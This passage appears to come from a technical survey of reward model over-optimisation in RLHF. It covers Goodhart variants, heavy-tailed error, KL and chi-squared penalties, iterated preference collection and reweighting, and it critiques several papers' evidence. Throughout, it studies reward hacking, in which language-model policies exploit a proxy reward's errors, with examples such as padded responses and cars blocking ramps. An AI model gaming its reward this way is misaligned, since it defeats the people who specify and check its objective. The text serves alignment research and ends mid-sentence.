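*Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the regressional kind as the easiest to overcome because Bayes' rule can correct for it. In the example, the correction halves every score. This makes the predictions accurate but doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n still returns the same response, and in KL-penalised training halving the scores is equivalent to doubling $\beta$. A Bayesian correction can change which response ranks first only if the reward model is known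 to be noisier on some responses than on others.

How far a model can be trusted within its training distribution depends on how strongly its predictions are optimised. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case with unlimited historical data in which every possible treatment is equally common. The fitted model's mean squared error can be arbitrarily small, yet the treatment it ranks highest has no benefit. The data included treatments like that one, but the model had the wrong form to fit them. Its errors on them barely affected the average error, but optimisation selected those treatments. Training data that covers every option is therefore weaker protection than it sounds, because what matters is how much weight the optimised policy puts on the options the model gets wrong.

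### True reward can fall when error depends on quality

The reassuring result for normal error relied on independence, a strong assumption. A footnote in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a counterexample without it. True reward is again normal with variance 1. When it lies between −1 and 1, the reward model adds normal error with variance 4, and otherwise it adds none. A reward model might behave roughly like this if it scored excellent and terrible answers reliably but mediocre ones erratically. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the reward model doesn't systematically overrate any kind of answer.

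Numerical integration gives the average true reward of the responses that score above a threshold:

| Minimum score | Share of responses kept | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.34 |

Average true reward rises, then loses more than half of the gain, even though one response in twenty still remains in the last row. Only about one response in 740 is good enough to merit a score above 3, while mediocre responses reach that score through error nearly 40 times as often. Kwa and colleagues say that the average approaches 0 as the threshold rises. It actually approaches 1, slowly, but their point stands because the average would grow without limit if the error were independent.

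A policy that is already good has a similar problem, because most changes make it worse. In an example from *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a proposed change lowers quality by 1 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1. A rule that accepts any change measured as an improvement would accept this one 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53, so the change appears to raise quality by 0.53 on average.

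Over-optimisation can occur in distribution, without a shift in prompts or new kinds of responses. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall in their training runs and mainly suspected extremal Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward model's error and the true reward were statistically dependent. Both explanations could be right, since responses from outside the training data may also have the largest errors.

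### Heavy-tailed error

True reward can also fall when error and quality are independent, if very large errors are common enough. Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that the error exceeds $t$. The error is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \exp(at)\,\bar F(t) = \infty \quad\text{for every } a > 0,$$

which means that the probability of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed by this definition, and power laws are heavy-tailed. With light-tailed error, a very high score usually combines good quality with some luck. With heavy-tailed error, it most likely comes from one enormous error on an otherwise ordinary response.

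Kwa and colleagues prove this for selecting responses that score above a threshold. They assume that error and true reward are independent, that true reward has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error, and that the error meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected responses returns to the reference policy's average, erasing any improvement from moderate selection. The lighter tail is essential because, if true reward and error had the same heavy-tailed distribution, the swapping argument would still apply and, on average, half of each score would come from true reward.

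El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between measure and goal among only the top-scoring options. When the goal and the error are both normal, the correlation falls to zero extremely slowly. When the error is exponential and the goal has an upper limit, the correlation reaches zero and further selection neither helps nor harms, which they call weak Goodhart. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation can turn negative, which they call strong Goodhart, and the highest-scoring options are then worse on average than those scoring slightly lower. The outcome can be far worse when the error depends on the goal. They construct an error that has the same mean and variance at every quality level but a thicker tail for worse outcomes, and selecting on the score then drives the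 goal towards minus infinity.

### Why a KL penalty may not protect true reward

In its central theorem, *Catastrophic Goodhart* assumes that scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. It proves that for any target $M$, however high, and any $\epsilon > 0$, however small, some policy has an average score above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference policy below $\epsilon$.

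The proof builds such a policy by raising the probability of responses that score above $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$, and leaving the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Reusing $\bar F(t)$ for the probability of a score above $t$, the gain and the cost are roughly

$$\text{gain in average score} \gtrsim \frac{c}{t}\cdot t = c, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} \lesssim \frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$$

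For a heavy-tailed distribution the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost shrinks to nothing as $t$ increases while the gain stays.

Suppose, for example, that scores exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, and take $c = 10$. With $t = 1{,}000$, the policy gives a response scoring above 1,000 once in every hundred answers. Its average score rises by about 15, and its KL divergence is 0.15 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). With $t = 100{,}000$, it gives a response scoring above 100,000 once in every ten thousand answers, and its average score rises by the same amount with a divergence of 0.0024 nats. If scores were normal with variance 1, the change with $t = 1{,}000$ would produce a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

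This does not raise average true reward when true reward is light-tailed, because a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy must then have almost the same average true reward. Kwa and colleagues call the combination of unlimited proxy reward and unimproved true reward catastrophic Goodhart. The result does not assume that the proxy's error is independent of true reward, and it applies to language models as long as the score depends only on the finished text. The formula for the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective also fails, because its normalising constant $Z(x)$ is infinite for every $\beta$.

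By contrast, they prove that if error and true reward are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without bound as $\beta$ approaches zero. The $1/\beta$ growth in the normal example is a special case of this result.

The theorem shows that harmful policies exist close to the reference policy, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow during training. Reinforcement learning can also reinforce only the responses it samples. In the example with $t = 1{,}000$, the reference policy produces a suitable response once in a billion draws. At 512 responses per step, the batch size in Huang and colleagues' dialogue experiments, the first would appear after about two million steps. Smaller errors might lead the policy to such responses sooner, but the theorem does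 not cover this. Capping the reward also rules out unlimited gains, though not smaller ones.

### How heavy the tails are in practice

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores looked approximately normal on 16,000 responses generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores looked approximately normal on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences with high scores. A policy that used the best one in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average score. A stronger search might find better exploits, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the error is light-tailed.

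Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, likewise note that common open reward models look light-tailed on in-distribution prompts, so they made the tails heavier themselves. They trained a small reward model on a public preference dataset, then used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on the same training split. For policy training, they raised the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses but gives extreme scores much more influence. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger gold reward model rose and then collapsed, while the proxy reward generally kept rising.

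Replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more heavily, made the gold reward rise and level off instead. A stronger overall penalty may explain part of the improvement, because Rényi divergence of the orders tested is never smaller than KL and the coefficient stayed at 1. The experiment shows that heavy tails can do damage on matched prompts, even when the ranking of responses is unchanged. It doesn't show whether any ordinary reward model has such tails. Zhang and colleagues name distribution shift as one possible source of extreme scores, so the light tails measured on familiar prompts may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

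### The claim that conservative training makes exploitation worse

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward hacking got worse as a policy's responses moved closer to the reward models' training data. If that result held up, distance from the training data would be a poor guide to the risk of exploitation.

They varied how conservative a policy was by training it with DPO, the method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective so that the policy itself supplies the reward:

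$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \log Z(x)\Big]$$

The last term is a constant for each prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss and leaves a loss that depends only on the policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

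With a larger $\beta$, a smaller change in probabilities is enough to fit a verdict, so the policy stays closer to the reference policy.

Sahoo and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on UltraFeedback at three values of $\beta$. They also trained three Qwen3-1.7B reward models on resampled versions of UltraFeedback. They then trained each Qwen3-14B policy with online reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using the average of the three reward models' scores as the reward. They measured true reward as the share of exactly correct answers.

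| $\beta$ | Hacking damage | Distance from reward models' data | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | about 0.175 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | between the others | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | about 0.163 | 2.09 |

Their explanation is that conservative training narrows the range of the policy's responses, the reward models disagree more within that range, and optimisation exploits the disagreement.

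The evidence is weak. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation between $\beta$ and damage, with p < 0.05, but three conditions can be ordered in only six ways, so chance would produce a perfect increasing order one time in six. They give one damage value per condition, without error bars or repeated seeds, although the benchmark protocol in their appendix specifies at least three seeds. They acknowledge that three values of $\beta$ and one model family are too few to generalise from, and that their fitted curve passes through all three points by construction.

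The conditions differ in their online penalty as well as their offline training, because the penalty's coefficient also scales with $\beta$. The most conservative policy therefore trained under the strongest online penalty. One would expect a stronger penalty to reduce exploitation, which makes the result more surprising if it is real, but the design can't separate the penalty's effect from that of the offline training.

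A more serious problem is the measure of damage. It starts from a gap,

$$\mathcal{G}(t) = \frac{\bar r_{\text{proxy}}(t)}{|\bar r_{\text{proxy}}(0)| + \varepsilon} - \frac{\bar r_{\text{true}}(t)}{|\bar r_{\text{true}}(0)| + \varepsilon},$$

where $t$ is the training step, each average reward is divided by its starting size, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The damage is the area under the positive parts of this curve. But the gap was negative for most of the training, and in the run with the lowest $\beta$ it swung to about −3 million. The formula gives a value of that size if measured accuracy was zero at the start and later reached about 36%. Steps with a negative gap add nothing to the damage, so the least conservative policy may owe its low figure partly to one bad initial measurement. Sahoo and colleagues read the negative gap as the proxy overestimating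 true performance, whereas by their definition it means that the normalised proxy was the lower of the two. They don't report raw accuracy, so it is unclear whether true reward fell in any run.

The proposed mechanism has little support either. Before online training, the three policies had almost identical entropy, a measure of how varied their output is, at 0.81 to 0.82. The most conservative policy gained a little entropy during training. Sahoo and colleagues state as a proposition that entropy falls or stays level as $\beta$ rises, but in the proof they derive the reverse.

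The experiment also does not test exploitation within the training distribution. The reward models were trained on UltraFeedback's general instructions but scored answers to maths problems, so the prompts differed from their training data. The reported distance is between a response and the average UltraFeedback example in the reward model's internal representation, and a response can be close to that average without resembling any training example. To test exploitation within the training distribution, the online prompts would also have to come from UltraFeedback.

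## How responses drift from the training data when the prompts stay the same

Reinforcement learning can move a policy's responses away from the reward model's training data even when the prompts stay the same. Each update makes high-scoring responses more probable, including those that score highly because of the reward model's errors. After many updates, the policy mostly writes responses that were rare among those the annotators compared. The reward model had few examples of such responses to learn from, so its errors on them tend to be larger, and the next update favors responses whose scores are inflated by these larger errors.

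The policy soon stops sampling responses that the reward model underrates and samples overrated ones more and more often. Nothing corrects this drift, because the reward model stays fixed and no annotator sees the new responses.

Response length gives a simple example. Let $z$ be a response's length, measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average, and suppose the reference policy's lengths are normally distributed. The true reward is $z - z^2/8$, so extra length helps up to $z = 4$ and then hurts. The reward model is linear in $z$. Fitted by least squares to the reference policy's responses, it adds one point per standard deviation of length. The optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ then has an average $z$ of $1/\beta$ and the same spread as the reference policy.

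| Policy's average length | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.2% |
| 8 | 32 | 8 | 0 | nearly 0% |

The last column shows the reward model's accuracy on pairs written by the current policy. It falls from nearly 100% to nearly 0%, although the reward model has not changed. More labelled pairs from the reference policy wouldn't help, because the fitted line would be the same.

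### The experiment with a gold reward model

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in 2022, using a design that most later work copies. They treated scores from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as true by definition. They used this gold reward model to score pairs of responses from a fine-tuned GPT-3 policy, and always labelled the higher-scoring response as the better one. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The prompts were the broad range of instructions used for InstructGPT.

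They described gold reward as a function of $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is known exactly, $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With the initial policy's gold reward set to zero, the curves that fitted were

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a_{\text{bon}} - b_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a_{\text{RL}} - b_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

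The coefficient $a$ reflects the early gain, and $b$ reflects how quickly further optimisation erodes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The length example follows this formula exactly, with $a = \sqrt{2}$ and $b = 1/4$. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently, returning to zero at $e$ times its peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

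Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. They picked it from several candidates because it fit the data best, and it can't hold near zero, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold reward and a smaller fall in it, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, because reward models trained on fewer were barely better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference, while using four times as many different comparisons helped. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a smaller one because it started out better, but its gold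 reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

At any given KL divergence, gold reward was about the same with the KL penalty as without it, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and they ran their other reinforcement learning experiments without the penalty. Reinforcement learning also had a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n at the same proxy reward, which makes KL divergence a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

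These smooth curves are averages, and single prompts can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 1,000 described a tornado, and its gold score was −0.34 although its proxy score was nearly four times the sponge's. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold reward model scored at 0.55, above the correct answer. The gold model therefore makes mistakes too, and Gao and colleagues say their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.

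### Why the gold reward fell

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which a learned relationship fails outside the range of the data. Independent normal noise alone would have slowed the rise in gold reward but not reversed it. They therefore attribute the lower initial slope of the gold curve to regressional Goodhart and the term in $b$ mostly to extremal Goodhart. If this is right, $b$ is smaller for larger reward models because they generalise better to unusual responses.

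This reading is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. As the previous section showed, noise that depends on quality can also produce a fall without any new kind of response. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to measure the proxy's errors on fresh responses at each distance and compare them with its errors on familiar ones.

The shape of the curve doesn't settle the question either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same hump with DPO and the related methods IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries at seven penalty strengths, and used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. With weak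 penalties, performance often peaked after a quarter of the training data and then declined. These methods don't use a separate reward model to score new responses, so they lack the usual form of the feedback loop.

### What later experiments changed

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also describes true reward rising and then falling as the usual result of optimising a fixed reward model. The distance at which the decline begins varies more than the early results suggested. Policy size made little difference to where true reward peaked in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but Rafailov and colleagues' smallest model over-optimised almost at once and their largest much less. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested an objective that encourages varied output instead of closeness to a reference policy. A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model over-optimised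 severely at a KL divergence that caused no immediate collapse in the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models. A KL limit that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another.

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each prompt makes a share $p$ of all responses relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

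$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first limit comes from the policy, because a small divergence can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by only a limited amount, even when every reward is known exactly. The second comes from the data, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and give a policy no basis for doing better than the best relevant one among them. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A larger budget risks over-optimisation, and a smaller one leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused.

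The law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It implies steeply diminishing returns. When data are the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion. The formula levels off but never falls, so it describes how much improvement the data can support, but not how much damage further optimisation does. The model behind the law also treats rewards as independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses that weren't part of it, whereas real reward models generalise to some extent.

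### Collecting new preferences as the policy changes

The obvious way to break the loop is to collect annotators' preferences on the policy's new responses and retrain the reward model. In this approach, called iterated RLHF, developers run several rounds of collecting preferences, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$ and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold reward is

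$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a_{\text{RL}} - b_{\text{RL}}\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,\big(a_{\text{RL}} - b_{\text{RL}}\log d + b_{\text{RL}}\log k\big)$$

The improvement over a single round is $b_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$. Each extra round adds less than the one before, and the part of the loss that comes from selecting random error doesn't shrink.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark for simulating human feedback. They trained the policy on different instructions from the same source, so they did not deliberately shift the prompts.

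In the first round, gold reward collapsed once divergence passed about 200 nats and ended below its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence whenever the policy restarted from the fine-tuned model. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and all of them still showed some over-optimisation.

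Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, but by the fourth round the pooled set was four times as large as the latest set, so its advantage may come only from having more data. The reward models trained on just the latest comparisons are better evidence about drift, because they prevented the collapse with no more data than the first-round model had. This suggests that comparing the policy's newer responses helps even without more data, though the result is based on four random seeds, half as many as the others.

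Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores as the policy trained. The distributions grew closer as the policy's responses became more like those in the latest comparisons, then moved apart again at higher divergence. The feedback loop would produce this pattern, but two sets of scores can have the same distribution and still differ on individual responses.

The starting point of each round mattered as much as the data. Restarting from the fine-tuned model was most reliable. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Its output had become less varied, which left later rounds with fewer alternatives to reinforce. Averaging the weights of the previous policy with those of its own starting point brought steady improvement but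 did not fix the worst runs. Gao and colleagues assumed in their prediction that distance accumulates from round to round. Continuing from the previous policy matches that assumption most closely, and it performed worst. A better reward model can stop a policy from learning new exploits without necessarily removing those it has already learned.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

New labels are slow and expensive to collect. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose reusing the old ones. They note that a reward model is usually misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. Training can then find only the closest fit, which depends on which responses the data contain.

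Let $\pi_1$ be the initial policy, which wrote the labelled responses, and $\pi_i$ a later one. With unlimited comparisons from $\pi_1$, training converges on the parameters $\varphi^\circ$ that have the lowest loss on $\pi_1$'s responses. The current update needs the parameters $\varphi^*$ that have the lowest loss on $\pi_i$'s responses. By definition,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\varphi^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\varphi^*)$$

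and in general the two sides are equal only at the first step. In statistical terms the estimate is inconsistent, because no amount of data makes it converge on the right value. In the length example, the best straight line for the reference policy has a slope of 1. For a policy whose average length is $m$, it has a slope of $1 - m/4$, which reaches zero exactly where extra length stops helping. If the reward model could represent the true reward perfectly, one set of parameters would be best for every policy and the argument would lapse. Misspecification is thus essential to it.

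Ackermann and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each labelled pair's loss by an importance weight, which is the pair's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the initial one:

$$w = \frac{\rho(x)\,\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}{\rho(x)\,\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

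The verdict's probability cancels because people's preferences haven't changed. The prompt distribution $\rho(x)$ cancels because the method assumes that reinforcement learning uses the same distribution of prompts as the comparisons. If the distributions differed, the ratio $\rho(x)/\rho_{\text{label}}(x)$ would remain, and it couldn't be calculated from the policies' probabilities, which concern only responses. The method therefore corrects for response drift but not for prompt shift.

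Recomputing the weights and retraining after every update would be too expensive, so they work in stages:

1. Train a reward model on the labelled pairs and optimise the policy against it for 100,000 samples.
2. Weight the same pairs for the current policy and train a new reward model on them.
3. Reset the optimiser and the network that predicts expected reward, and make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty.
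4. Continue training the policy, then repeat.

In the length example with $\beta = 0.5$, the average length would go from 2 to 3 to 3.5, approaching the ideal of 4. If the reference moved but the reward model stayed the same, the average would go from 2 to 4 to 6 to 8, so the responses would improve at first and then lose all of that improvement.

The experiments used the same set of prompts for fine-tuning, comparisons and reinforcement learning. The gold reward model, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, labelled 278,496 pairs for each policy. The table shows the share of prompts on which the gold model preferred the policy's response to the one in the dataset. TL;DR is the collection of Reddit posts and summaries, and the version of AlpacaFarm used here is limited to short answers.

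| Task and policy | Fine-tuned only | Standard reinforcement learning | One retraining | Two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
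| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three random seeds, and the others come from single runs. The gains on AlpacaFarm are small enough that chance could explain some of them. The gains on summarisation are large, and they also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano, an OpenAI language model, did both the labelling and the judging. In that test, the win rate rose from 57.0% with standard training to 70.4% with two retrainings. The retraining added about a fifth to the running time.

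It is less clear that the importance weights cause the improvement. In a single-seed comparison on summaries, standard training had a win rate of 59.6%, and the full method with two retrainings had 71.7%. Moving only the KL reference and keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, about two thirds of the improvement.

The weights were also much weaker than the theory requires. Exact weights vary so widely that a few pairs dominate. In the length example at an average length of 2, all 278,496 pairs would carry about as much information as 93 equally weighted ones. To avoid this, Ackermann and colleagues capped the ratio at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. No pair could have a weight above 1.0023, and a pair that had become $10^{40}$ times less likely would still have a weight of about 0.91. Exponents up to 30 times larger also beat standard training but gave no consistent further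 gain.

The paper's ablations don't include a reward model retrained on equally weighted pairs, which would have been a useful control. Its random errors would have differed somewhat from the first model's, so responses that exploited the first model might have stopped earning high rewards even without any correction for drift. The inconsistency argument is sound for a misspecified reward model, but it is unclear from these results how much of the practical gain comes from correcting the inconsistency.

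Other methods update the reward model during training without new human labels. Huang and colleagues feed the policy's internal states into the reward model so its scores can adapt as the policy changes. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model that scores a group of the policy's current responses, discards the ambiguous ones and trains on the rest as good or bad examples. Because these labels come from the reward model's own scores, a padded response could be labeled good if the model already overrates padding. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other in this way and end up with the same blind spots.

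### A correlation that breaks under optimisation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build the drift into their definition of reward hacking. They argue that a reasonable proxy tracks the true reward on ordinary behaviour. Let $p$ and $q$ be the proxy and true rewards, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The proxy is reasonable if its correlation with the true reward under that policy, $c = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[p\,q]$, is positive. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

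One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow. Average speed is a good proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. Cars trained to maximise it learned to block the motorway's entry ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved fast while everyone else waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking is stricter than that of over-optimisation. In the length example, the correlation is 0.985, and true reward starts to fall at 8 nats but stays above the reference policy's level until 32 nats. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs only beyond 32 nats.

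They also derive a penalty that guards against it, based on the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2\right] - 1$$

When the reference policy wrote the labelled responses and the prompts match, this is the square of the earlier coverage coefficient, minus 1. The proxy can be split as $p = c\,q + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,u$, where $u$ has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy and no correlation with $q$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference policy to $\pi$ can raise the average of $u$ by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Rearranging gives

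$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[q] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[p] - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

If the right-hand side is positive, the policy has improved on the reference. The guarantee is conservative. In the length example, it is strongest at an average length of about 1.6, well below the true optimum of 4.

Laidlaw and colleagues prefer chi-squared divergence to KL divergence because it penalises rare responses much more heavily. When the policy makes a response 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence adds about 7 to the KL divergence and about 1,000 to the chi-squared divergence. The difference matters most for policies like those Kwa and colleagues constructed, which earn extremely high scores from very rare responses. Their example policy has a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

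In practice, the chi-squared penalty had only a small advantage over the KL penalty for language models. Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model to measure true reward, which was 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 after training with no penalty. The best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94 and the best KL penalty 16.81. Both were more than 7.6 above training with no penalty, a far larger gain than the 0.13 between them. That 0.13 is also smaller than the standard deviation across random seeds, which was 0.27 under KL, though only 0.07 under chi-squared.

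In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider this guarantee weak in the worst case. They train the policy against the least favourable true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their solution subtracts $\mathbb{E}_\pi[p]^2$, the part of the shift that raises the proxy itself, from the $\chi^2$ under the square root. Their method had better worst-case reward than the original in all their test environments. Both methods require a value for $c$, which developers can only estimate because the true reward is hidden.

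Training a reward model on pairwise comparisons leaves an arbitrary constant in its scores for each prompt. The correlation is calculated over all prompts together, so it also depends on these constants. A reward model could have a high correlation because it gives higher scores to answers to easy prompts, where most answers are good, and still rank the answers to each prompt badly.

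## How reward models score responses to unfamiliar prompts

A reward model can score every answer to a prompt too high by the same amount, or it can misjudge how the answers compare. Usually only the second kind of error affects training. Suppose three answers to a tax question have true rewards of −2, −1 and 1. A reward model that scores them 1, 2 and 4 is wrong by 3 points each time, but it ranks them correctly, so the policy still learns to prefer the best answer. A reward model that scores them −2, 1 and −1 has a smaller mean squared error (2.7 instead of 9), but it trains the policy to prefer the second-best answer to the best one.

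### Errors that cancel

Suppose a reward model adds a constant $c(x)$ to every score for a prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two scores, so pairwise training can't correct the constant. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) proves that the gradients of any pairwise loss, taken with respect to the scores for one prompt, sum to zero. Training therefore doesn't raise or lower all of a prompt's scores together, and the constant on an unfamiliar prompt is a by-product of how the network generalises.

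The constant also drops out of many reinforcement learning updates. Like RLOO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares the scores of several responses to the same prompt. The resulting number, the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers a response's probability. In GRPO, as *J4R* (2025) sets out, it is the score minus the group's average $\bar r$, divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

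$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_R} = \frac{(r_i + c) - (\bar r + c)}{\sigma_R}$$

*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a paper on coding agents, notes the same exact cancellation for any offset that a whole group shares.

The optimum of the KL-penalised objective doesn't change either. In its exact solution, adding $c(x)$ to the reward multiplies both the exponential and the normalising constant $Z(x)$ by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so the factor cancels.

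*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, proves both this result and the one for Bradley-Terry probabilities. The error that matters for training is therefore what remains after subtracting the prompt's average error:

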